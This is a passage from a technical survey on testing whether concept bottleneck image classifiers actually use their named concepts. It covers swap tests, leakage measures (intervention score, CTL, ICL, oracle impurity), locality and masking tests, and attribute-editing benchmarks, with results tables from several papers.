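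Failure is also hard to interpret, because the fitting may have missed a good solution. Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that stitching supports firm conclusions either way. Balogh and Jelasity still accept failure under task-loss matching as evidence that two representations differ. Their view is more convincing for concept bottleneck models with linear heads, because fitting a linear layer in front of a fixed linear head with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

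A randomly initialised network is a useful control for any fitted layer or refitted head, because its accuracy shows how much the fitting can achieve without a trained detector. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends it for measuring "unwanted learning". The control is especially important here because heads trained on many arbitrary concept scores can classify well. But it does not catch every problem, since Hernandez and colleagues found that random networks mostly gave low accuracy while trained ones still matched at implausibly distant layers.

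Direct swaps avoid the problems a fitted layer introduces, but two detectors can still produce the same scores from different evidence. If grey-legged birds always stand beside a pond, as in the earlier example, one detector could respond to the legs and the other to the water, and each would work perfectly with the other's head.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, developed a way to expose such differences. They trained one network on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class, and another on the original images. Under ordinary stitching, the two networks' deeper layers appeared highly similar. They then created images from random noise that the first network represented almost exactly like real ones, and fitted the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's responses to them. The measured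 similarity on real images fell to chance, because the two networks ignored different features of the images.

### Choosing models that make a swap informative

Training models with different random seeds is the swap test that takes the least effort, and a large drop between them is informative. A small drop is less informative if the models share a pretrained network. Cunningham's results suggest changing the starting weights of the whole detector, ideally by using networks with different architectures or pretraining data. Training from scratch also works in principle, but the detectors must become accurate enough for a fair comparison.

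Using different training data can help if the data sets don't share the same shortcuts. Random halves of one data set would have different accidental patterns, but both would still contain the same ponds. Photographs from different places, or x-rays from different hospitals, are more likely to have different shortcuts. The test images should also include cases where either the shortcut or the concept is present without the other. Splitting CUB would leave little data for training, because its full training set has only about 24 images per species.

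One could also split the birds by species, train a detector on one half and a head on the other, and test them together on images of the head's species. A detector that had only learned to recognise its own species and output their attributes would not have learned which attributes to output for the new ones. Some loss of accuracy would be normal even for a faithful detector, because the new birds may look different in other ways.

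Using different tasks makes the test stronger, because class information from one task may be useless for another. The artificial scenes of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suit this because they have four tasks based on the same ten concepts. One could take a detector trained with labels that depend on shape and colour and connect it to a head trained with labels that depend on colour and size. If the "small" unit encoded shape, the head would make errors that it would not make with a faithful detector.

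It can also help to include a detector that never trained on the class labels, because connecting it to a joint head can reveal a code that all the joint models share. In Cunningham's experiments, a joint head reached about 70% with its own detector, while sequential models reached only about 40% with heads trained on their own scores. A joint head would probably do no better than about 40% with those sequential scores. The reverse swap, which gives a joint detector's scores to a sequential head, would miss the problem because the sequential head did better with those scores. Part of the drop could still come from joint training improving recognition of real concepts, so both detectors' scores also need checking against reliable concept labels.

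## Scoring individual concepts and the head's use of them

A swap test gives one accuracy for each pairing of a detector with a head. A low accuracy doesn't show which of the 112 concepts caused it, and a high one may only mean that the models share a code. Other measures apply to one trained model at a time, and several give a separate result for each concept.

### Balanced accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 5% of birds have a yellow crown, a detector that always answers "absent" is right 95% of the time without recognising a single yellow crown. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving equal weight to images with and without the concept:

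balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of present cases reported as present + share of absent cases reported as absent)

A detector that always answers "absent" scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez calculated balanced accuracy for each of the 112 bird concepts and added a permutation test. The test shuffles a concept's labels among the images many times and recalculates the balanced accuracy after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a balanced accuracy at least as high as the real labels give. They called a concept unreliable if its balanced accuracy was below 0.6 or its p-value was above 0.05.

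Under joint training, balanced accuracy averaged 0.910 across concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and no concept was unreliable. The average is lower than the concept agreement of 95.7%, which suggests that the detectors miss present concepts more often than they report absent ones. For example, if 10% of birds have a concept, a detector that correctly classifies 84% of the birds with it and 98% of those without it has a balanced accuracy of 0.91 but an ordinary accuracy of 96.6%.

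This result rules out broken detectors, but the criteria are lenient enough for mediocre ones to pass. With 5,794 test images and a concept present in 10% of them, a balanced accuracy of about 0.51 is usually enough for a p-value below 0.05. The cut-off of 0.6 is therefore nearly always the stricter criterion, and it lies more than ten standard deviations below the average.

A high balanced accuracy is also less informative when the concept labels are assigned by species, because a detector could then score 1.0 on every concept just by recognising the species. The measure uses thresholded scores, so it doesn't distinguish 0.95 from 0.75.

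### Scrambling the head's inputs

A head might classify birds by how many concepts are present instead of which ones. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested for this by giving each trained head the true concept labels and then scrambling them in two ways.

One test permutes the concepts across the head's inputs, so the value for grey legs might go to the input for black wings. Each bird keeps the same number of present concepts, so a head that only counted them would be as accurate as before.

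The other test shuffles each concept separately across the images. A crow might get a gull's leg colour and a wren's wing colour. Each concept stays as common as before, but the combinations no longer belong to real birds.

Both tests reduced the heads' accuracy from about 100% to 0.5%, which is chance level for 200 species. With 1,000 permutations, the p-values were below 0.002. The heads therefore depend on which concepts are present and on how they combine.

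For the bird models, it was almost certain before testing that the head does more than count the concepts present. With 112 concepts, there are only 113 possible counts, so a head that only counted could get at most 113 of the 200 species right, which an accuracy near 100% already rules out. The tests are more useful for tasks with few classes, where a count could be enough to identify the class.

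Neither test can detect leakage, because both give the head true concept labels instead of the detector's scores. If a detector gives two black-winged species scores of 0.95 and 0.75 for black wings, the head receives a 1 for both in these tests. To find out whether the head depends on the difference, one has to compare its performance on the detector's scores with its performance on yes-or-no values.

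### The intervention score

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* makes such a comparison with an intervention score:

S = A_ref − A_true

A_true is the oracle-head accuracy. Its baseline, A_ref, is the accuracy of the same kind of head trained on the true concept values. The baseline accounts for errors caused by an incomplete concept set or a head that is too simple.

The score doesn't depend on the order of the interventions, because it is calculated only from the end result. If independent training succeeds on a model with yes-or-no concept values, the score is 0 by construction, because the model's own head is the reference head.

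The researchers picked three pairs of models in which both models had almost the same concept and label accuracy but behaved differently under intervention. TabularToy is a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task that includes all three concepts, dSprites contains images of simple white shapes, and 3dshapes contains images of objects in a coloured room.

| Data set | Head's input and λ | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
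|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The 3dshapes pair is the clearest. The task has six concepts and twelve classes. For half of the object shapes, the floor and wall colours determine which of four classes is correct. For the other half, the object's colour, size and orientation determine which of eight is correct. The true concepts therefore determine the label completely, and the reference head has an accuracy of 1.000.

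Both models were perfect on the usual measures. But when the researchers gave the λ = 0.01 model the true value of every concept, its label accuracy fell to about 33%, compared with about 12.5% for always guessing one of the most common classes.

These corrections changed almost none of the model's yes-or-no answers, because its concept accuracy was already 1.000. They only moved scores that were already on the correct side of 0.5 to exactly 0 or 1. The head must therefore have depended on differences between scores on the same side of the threshold. Concept accuracy and balanced accuracy can both be 1.0 despite this dependence.

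The pairs show that the accuracies can hide a large difference, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose the pairs to make this point. In the TabularToy pair, some of the difference could also come from the numbers used for "present" and "absent" when the head takes logits.

A score based on label accuracy alone would miss all three differences. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's label accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts. This works when the concepts don't fully determine the label. On photographs of clothing with eight concepts such as "tops", which covers both T-shirts and pullovers, the true concepts gave 60.0% accuracy and a jointly trained model reached 91.2%, so at least 31 points must have come from something other than the concepts.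 But when the true concepts allow 100% accuracy, as in all three pairs above, the measure is always 0 because no model can do better.

### Intervening with the model's own answers

Replacing predicted concepts with their true values can raise accuracy by correcting concept errors and lower it by removing leaked information, and the intervention score measures only the net effect. *Measuring What Matters* separates the two effects by replacing each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. For example, 0.75 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. The answers stay the same, so any fall in accuracy must come from losing other information in the scores.

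The test used artificial pictures of two types of robot, with concepts such as foot shape. The table shows the change in label accuracy, in points, on the robots that were intervened on. The label-free models get their concept labels from CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a text.

| Model | Concepts | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | those in the true labelling rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
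| Concept embedding | those in the true labelling rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Label-free | body parts, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free | written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

Setting the concepts to their true values raises the concept embedding model's accuracy by 18 points, but setting them to the model's own answers lowers it by 16.4 points. A test with true values alone would miss this considerable loss, because the benefit of correcting the model's errors outweighs it. For the label-free models, true values lower accuracy, and most or all of that loss also occurs when no answer changes.

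The researchers attribute the damage in the label-free models to leakage. Some of it may instead occur because replacing a score of 0.55 with 1 also removes legitimate information about the detector's uncertainty. Their procedure makes this more likely because it selects the concepts whose correction has the best chance of changing the prediction, and these are often uncertain. Repeating the test only on scores close to 0 or 1 would reduce this problem.

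### Concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage

The intervention score covers all the concepts at once, so it can't identify which ones leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* therefore adds two measures that quantify leakage, in the mutual-information sense, for each concept or pair of concepts.

The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

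Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. Dividing by H(Y) expresses the extra information as a fraction of that uncertainty, so CTL lies between 0 and 1. If the difference is negative, the score contains less information about the label than the true concept does. The researchers treat this as poor concept learning and set CTL to 0. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

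The interconcept leakage (ICL) of concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares how closely a model's scores for two concepts are related with how closely the true concepts are related. Black wings and black plumage often occur together in birds, so their scores should be related too, and only the excess counts as leakage. A model's ICL is the average over all pairs of concepts.

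In the example of two equally common black-winged species with scores of 0.95 and 0.75, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The true concept value is the same for both species, so it gives 0 bits of information about the label. The score identifies the species every time, so it gives 1 bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum, while concept accuracy is 100%.

CTL would also be 1 if the scores were 0.95 and 0.949, because mutual information depends only on whether the scores distinguish the two species, however small the gap. A head would need a very large weight to use a gap this small. CTL therefore measures the information in a score but not how the head uses it.

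CTL values are also hard to compare between tasks. Suppose there are 200 equally common species, half with black wings, and the detector gives one black-winged species its own score. That adds about 0.04 bits of information about the label, whose entropy is 7.6 bits, so CTL for this concept is only 0.005. Yet the score would mislead a user about that species just as it would in the two-species case.

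CTL and ICL also can't detect relabelling, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the values are called. In the toy case with four classes of bird, grey legs and black wings each provide 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the class. If a detector swaps the two concepts, each score still provides 1 bit, and both CTL and ICL are 0. The same is true if it inverts "grey legs". The intervention score detects both faults: it is 0.5 for the swap and 1 for the inversion.

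CTL and ICL can also miss information that is spread over several scores. Suppose small deviations in two scores go in the same direction for species A and in opposite directions for species B. If each direction is equally common, neither score alone is informative about the species and the two scores are unrelated overall, so CTL and ICL are both 0. A head with a hidden layer could still identify the species from the pair.

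### Estimating mutual information from concept scores

The researchers estimated mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Counting how often each combination of values occurs works for yes-or-no values but not for concept scores. A score can take any value between 0 and 1, and hardly any two images have exactly the same one.

To estimate I(A; B) from N images, the method looks at A and B together and finds the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour. The researchers used k = 3. The method then counts how many other images lie within that distance on A alone, n_A, and on B alone, n_B. If A and B are unrelated, images with similar values of A have scattered values of B. The third neighbour is then far away, and both counts are large. If A and B are closely related, the third neighbour is close and the counts are small. In its basic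 form, the estimate is

I(A; B) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The result is an estimate, and its bias depends on how many numbers represent each concept. In concept embedding models, the head receives a vector for each concept. Subtracting the information in a single true value from the estimated information in a vector of 16 numbers would mix leakage with estimation bias. The researchers therefore did not calculate CTL for the vectors, but compared the vectors of different models without subtracting a baseline.

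They also calculated CTL and ICL for the concept probabilities of these models. As concept supervision became stronger, the leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. The true concepts in these data sets were almost or completely unrelated to each other, so accurate concepts can't explain the increase. A low CTL for the probabilities is therefore weak evidence against leakage if the head uses something other than the probabilities.

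### The oracle impurity score

An older measure, the oracle impurity score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2023, avoids estimating mutual information. For each pair of concepts i and j, one trains a small neural network to predict the true value of concept j from the score of concept i, much as Mahinpei and colleagues did to find the missing concept z in the scores for x and y. The AUCs of these networks form a k × k matrix π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), contains the AUCs when the networks receive true concept values. The score is

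OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the two matrices)

An AUC usually lies between 0.5 and 1, so each difference is at most 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the result between 0 and 1.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports two faults in this measure. It was clearly above 0 for models with independent training and yes-or-no concepts, even though these models can't leak, and it was about as high for them as for models with a lot of leakage. CTL and ICL were close to 0 for the models that can't leak. One likely reason is that squaring the differences removes their sign. If a detector makes mistakes and its scores predict the concepts less well than the true values do, the impurity score rises just as it does when they predict the concepts better.

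The other fault is instability. Each evaluation trains new networks from random starting weights, so repeated evaluations of one model gave very different results. The confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish the models in the three pairs. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model each time.

Even a stable version would miss information about the label, since it measures only how well each score predicts the other concepts. In the two-species example, where CTL is 1, there might be no other concept for the black-wings score to predict.

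### How well the leakage scores predict interventions

To compare the three measures, the researchers trained models with different values of λ, some with probabilities as the head's input and some with logits. They then calculated each measure's correlation with the intervention score. They used two versions of each data set, one where the true concepts were nearly or completely unrelated and one where they were strongly related.

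| Data set | True concepts | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites | unrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes | unrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy | strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL's correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 and were higher than the oracle impurity score's in all six cases. The lowest correlation had a p-value of 0.059, and the other five were below 0.02. The researchers say that both of their measures systematically outperform the impurity score, but this overstates the results for ICL, whose correlation was slightly lower than the impurity score's in three of the six cases.

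A correlation of 0.84 means that CTL accounts for about 71% of the variation in the intervention score, and a correlation of 0.54 means about 29%. Some of this is expected, because a low λ both increases leakage and makes interventions fail. The correlations therefore don't show whether CTL can rank models with the same λ. CTL correctly ranked the two TabularToy models, which both had λ = 5, but that is only one case.

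The correlation should not be perfect either. The researchers regard poor performance under intervention as proof of leakage, but good performance as only weak evidence against it, because a model can leak and still classify well from the true concepts. A high CTL may therefore be correct even when the intervention score is 0. However, poor performance is not quite proof of leakage, because relabelling also causes it.

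The researchers propose a cautious rule for comparing two kinds of model, under which one leaks more than the other if its CTL and ICL are both clearly higher, or if one measure is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one measure is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, the comparison is inconclusive. Using this rule, they found more leakage with incomplete concept sets in eight of nine comparisons, and with a head too simple for the task in seven of nine.

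The values for single concepts may be more useful in practice. A high CTL for "grey legs" indicates that correcting this concept could make the prediction worse, so a developer could check it first or tell users not to rely on it.

### Training on shuffled concept labels

Leakage tests can also measure how much information a type of model can pass when its concepts are meaningless. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this by retraining models on shuffled concept labels, which keep their original frequencies and combinations but no longer match the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, chance accuracy is 1%.

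| Type of model | Label accuracy with shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts | 1.0% |
| Latent-class, with yes-or-no concepts | 1.0% |
| Stochastic, which models correlations between concepts | 5.0% |
| Label-free, with continuous activations | 65.3% |

In another of the paper's experiments, the label-free model reached 64.8% with the real concept labels, so replacing the concepts with meaningless ones barely changed its label accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that heads can classify well from many arbitrary soft scores.

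A model that fails this test may leak less when its concept labels are real, because accurate concepts help predict the task label and hidden information is then less useful. The test also requires retraining the model, so its result reflects the design and training method more than any particular finished model.

The paper's other test compares oracle-head accuracy with the model's own accuracy. It applies to the finished model but has no reference head. Two of the models passed it on CIFAR-100 by rising to 75.1%, but each would still have an intervention score of 0.05 if a reference head could reach 80%. Both models stopped at exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that 75.1% is close to the limit for these concepts.

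*Measuring What Matters* made the same comparison on photographs of 25 bird species, using the original labels for each image. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% in a model with human concept labels, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% in a label-free model. A user who looked only at the initial accuracies would have chosen the label-free model, whose concepts were of little use for corrections. These figures come from one training run, but the gap is large.

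### Models that bypass their concepts

CTL and ICL assume that the label prediction depends on the concept scores, which isn't always true of energy-based concept bottleneck models. These models learn functions that measure how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, and they predict by searching for the best fit. One of these functions connects the image directly to the label.

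*Measuring What Matters* calculated both leakage measures for four types of model on the robot pictures, with one training run each:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model has almost no measurable leakage because it predicts the label almost entirely from the image. At prediction time, the link between image and label has a weight of 1, and the link between concepts and label has a weight of 0.01. Since the concept scores hardly affect the label prediction, they don't need to contain extra class information, and they could be perfectly accurate while explaining almost nothing about the decision.

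The test with the model's own answers does expose the problem. After an intervention, the energy-based model switches to predicting the label from the concept values. In the same experiment, intervening with its own thresholded answers lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points on the robots the researchers intervened on, even though no answer changed.

The ordinary model in the table shows the opposite mismatch. Its CTL was 0.052, but replacing its scores with its own thresholded answers did not change its accuracy. The scores contained extra information, but the head didn't use it, probably because this head works with yes-or-no values.

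For models with a separate channel that carries information past the concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues measure directly how much the prediction depends on each route. Let v(S) be how much the channels in S reduce the label loss compared with having no information. The importance of the concept channel c is its average contribution with and without the side channel s:

φ_c = ½ × [v(c) + v(c, s) − v(s)]

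They define φ_s in the same way and calculate the concept channel importance as φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s). This is 0 if the concepts add nothing to the side channel, and 0.5 if either channel alone would perform as well as both together. They recommend a value above 0.5, and on the clothing images, models with higher values gained more accuracy from interventions.

This measure detects a bypass but not leakage within the concept scores. Every model without a side channel has a concept channel importance of 1, even the 3dshapes model that lost two thirds of its accuracy when it received the true concepts.

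## Altering the image to see what a detector responds to

If grey-legged birds always stand beside a pond and other birds never do, a "grey legs" detector that responds to the water passes the swap test, and its concept accuracy and leakage scores are perfect too. Its scores differ from those of a detector that responds to the legs only on images that the data set lacks:

| Image | Score based on the legs | Score based on the water |
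|---|---|---|
| grey legs, pond | 1 | 1 |
| other legs, no pond | 0 | 0 |
| grey legs, no pond | 1 | 0 |
| other legs, pond | 0 | 1 |

To tell the detectors apart, researchers have to find or create images like the last two, or hide the legs and check whether the score falls.

### How correlated concepts lead to wrong evidence

Two properties don't have to coincide perfectly for a detector to use one in place of the other. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, calculate how well a model could predict a concept, such as a yellow belly, from other concepts alone. Suppose there are s clues, such as "the breast is yellow". Each clue applies to at least a share β of the birds, and when it applies, it gives the wrong answer with probability at most α. A predictor that uses the first clue that applies then has an error of at most

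α + (1 − β)ˢ

With five clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.5, the error is at most 5.1%, even though the predictor never uses the belly. The proof assumes the clues are independent, but bird concepts often aren't, and five clues that always apply to the same birds are no better than one.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) showed in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that trained detectors do make such substitutions. They rendered scenes of two to four objects, with six possible shapes as the concepts, and trained detectors on concept labels alone. In one data set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. On new scenes where the two shapes varied separately, the detector was right about the torus 99.5% of the time but about the icosphere only 43.1%.

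If scenes with two, three and four different shapes were equally common, a detector that reported an icosphere whenever it recognised a torus would score about 44%. So the detector had probably learned to recognise the torus and reported both shapes whenever a torus appeared. Results for other pairs were less clear. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy fell to 66% for cubes and 78% for spheres.

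With the full training set of 10,000 scenes, icosphere accuracy began to fall only at a correlation of about 0.9, but with less data it began to fall at lower correlations. At a correlation of 0.89 with half the data, accuracy on an ordinary test set did not reveal the problem, because the test scenes had the same correlation as the training scenes.

The label loss did not contribute to these failures. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez cite this kind of confounding as one reason training only on concept labels is not a complete remedy.

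Researchers can sometimes check for the problem without new images by comparing a concept's accuracy on images that follow the usual pattern with its accuracy on images that break it. On the CUB birds, Heidemann and colleagues found the largest gaps for the most strongly correlated concepts, such as yellow underparts and a yellow belly. But strong correlations leave few images that break the pattern, and in a collection of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images for the comparison.

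### What saliency maps can and cannot show

The earliest evidence about which parts of an image bird detectors respond to came from saliency maps. The simplest kind uses the derivative of a concept score with respect to each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up these derivatives as a blank or noisy image gradually changes into the photograph.

Margeloiu and colleagues' maps did not single out the wing or the leg, whether training was joint or independent. Their maps for bill shape did not single out the bill either. The models predicted the concepts correctly on all of these photographs, so wrong predictions don't explain why the maps failed to single out these parts.

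A saliency map can help in choosing which parts of an image to test, but it isn't enough to show what the detector depends on. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing the leg. Different methods can also produce different maps for the same score. Even a map that highlights the right place can be misleading, because a deep network's internal features for that place may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

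*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the maps peak on or near the right part. It counted a hit if a 90-by-90-pixel window around the map's peak touched the annotated part, a lenient test because a peak beside the part still counts. On CUB, twelve existing types of model scored between 22% and 56%, with 53% for joint training and 56% for sequential training.

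Their own model scored 98% because they also trained it on annotations of where each part is. When they removed all the training losses that used these annotations, the score fell to 18%, although the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. So one could infer almost nothing about where the maps peaked from how well the model predicted the concepts.

One of these losses trained the concept scores to fall when the named part was hidden. Removing only this loss left the maps in the right place, with the hit rate on CUB barely changing from 98.4% to 98.2%. But the scores then depended less on what was in that place. Across six data sets, the average fall in a concept's score when the researchers hid its region shrank from 0.20–3.26 standard deviations to 0.10–0.84.

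### Removing the named part

Heidemann and colleagues edited a bird photograph to remove the bill, and then the whole head. Without the bill, their detectors still gave high scores to "black bill", "bill shorter than head" and "all-purpose bill shape". Two of these scores stayed high even without the head. This is only one photograph, but it shows more directly than a saliency map that a bill detector can respond to something other than the bill.

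Their traffic-sign example shows that erasing part of an image can reveal a fault that an accuracy comparison misses. The digits 1 and 2 often appear on the same signs. The detector for "1" seemed sound because it was about equally accurate whether or not the digits appeared together. But erasing the 2 changed its score, while erasing the 1 barely affected it.

Any edit might disturb a detector simply because the image looks unusual. Saralajew and colleagues controlled for this by comparing blurs of the named part with blurs of a random area or an unrelated part. In a concept embedding model for the bird images, blurring the named part lowered its concept score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 for a random blur. Blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did use those pixels, even though the concept scores barely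 changed.

They also built a detector that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could trace a score to its source exactly. The labels it trained on affected which patches it used:

| Concept labels | Head concepts: peak near the right part | Body concepts: peak near the right part |
|---|---|---|
| Species-level | 80% | 18% |
| Per-image | 59% | 46% |

With species-level labels, the detector often used the head to score wing, body and tail concepts, because the head identifies the species well. Blurring parts of the image confirmed this. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135. Per-image labels only reduced this reliance on the head. Even with them, the peak was near the right part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4%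 of leg concepts.

Restricting the detector to small patches removed much of the species information from its concept scores. A linear classifier identified the species from these scores 43% of the time, compared with 72% when it used scores from a similar detector whose features could draw on the whole image. Small patches prevent the detector from combining distant parts of the bird, but it can still score a concept from the wrong patch.

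### Locality tests

Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it, such as the tail pixels for tail colour. A detector respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect its score. They measure locality in three ways.

*Locality leakage* is the largest change in a score that any alteration outside the local region can cause, averaged over the k concepts:

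(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ equals x inside the region of concept j

Locality leakage, despite its name, does not measure class information in the scores. The researchers adjusted the pixels outside a concept's region step by step to find the alteration that changed the detector's score most. Their test images contained triangles and squares in fixed positions, and the shape in one position was unrelated to the shapes in the others, so there was no shortcut to learn. The detectors reached perfect concept accuracy, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. The oracle impurity score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for any number of layers, so it did not reveal this difference between networks.

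These alterations can look like nothing the detector would meet in practice. *Locality masking* is more realistic. It covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept and measures the average change in the score. The researchers applied it to the shapes, to CUB and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Data | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
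|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | concept bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the shapes, the ordinary model has the maximum locality leakage of 1.0 but does well under masking. It mostly uses the right region, though carefully chosen pixels elsewhere can override that region. The masking result is more relevant for judging whether a concept's name describes what the score measures on ordinary images.

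On the birds, masking the right part has almost the same effect as masking a wrong one. In one example, covering the tail did not change the prediction of tail colour. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models as a partial remedy because they show less locality leakage on the shapes. The masking results don't support this, since the two masks have nearly the same effect on those models in all three data sets.

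A stable score under masking is sometimes justified. A white-tailed bird still has a white tail when the tail is hidden, and if the labels describe the bird rather than the photograph, inferring the colour from the rest of the body is reasonable. But a user who thinks the score describes only what is visible would be misled.

*Locality intervention* compares the scores of real images that have the same true value for a concept and takes the largest difference. This difference fell as the training data included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on the birds and everyday scenes. However, like an ordinary test set, this measure uses only images in the data set, so it can miss problems that appear only on other images.

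### Evidence that better data help

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, argue that the bird results reflect the data more than concept bottleneck models themselves. They made images each showing three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the type of poker hand as the label. The labels were accurate for every image, and each card appeared in many combinations.

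They traced each concept score back through the network to see how much each part of the image contributed. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive contribution came from the correct card. In a network trained without concept labels, that share was 30% to 40%, about what an even split among three cards would give.

In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the straight flush, so nothing in the training data showed which card had which name. Most concept detectors used the wrong cards, although concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with the varied hands. Variety did not always prevent this, since the five of diamonds appeared in three types of hand that had no other card in common, but its detector still used the five of clubs.

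Results on chest x-rays were more mixed. With labels for each image, the maps for different findings highlighted different areas, often overlapping the regions radiologists had outlined. But even for the best findings, less than 40% of the positive contribution fell inside the outlines. When the researchers kept only x-rays with one fixed combination of findings, the maps for all the findings looked nearly the same. These models also had less training data and lower concept accuracy, which might explain part of the difference.

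Saliency methods indicate that an ordinary concept bottleneck model can learn to use the right evidence on playing cards. But cards are an easy case because their symbols are clearly separated, while a bird's belly and breast are next to each other and usually the same colour.

### Replacing one attribute at a time

If grey legs are replaced with red ones, the "red legs" score should rise and the "grey legs" score should fall, whereas covering the legs leaves the correct scores unclear. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses generated photographs with this kind of replacement, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

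Image generators asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tend to draw a normal Blue Jay. The researchers therefore generated two images from the same random noise, one of a jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two processes wherever their predictions were similar, loosening this link as the images took shape. They made 500 images for each combination of species and attribute and kept the 50 that an automatic checker scored as most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations. The final set has 38,400 images, covering 33 species and 32 attributes.

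The researchers tested the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 bird concepts. The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped detecting the old one. The last column gives concept accuracy on real CUB photographs for the tested attributes.

| Model | Concept labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
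| Independent | species-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint | species-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Concept embedding | species-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Independent | per-image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Joint | per-image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 83.4% |

People scored 94.0% on the new attributes and 96.8% on the old ones, so the changes were easy to see. The models' accuracy on real photographs did not indicate how badly they would do on the altered ones.

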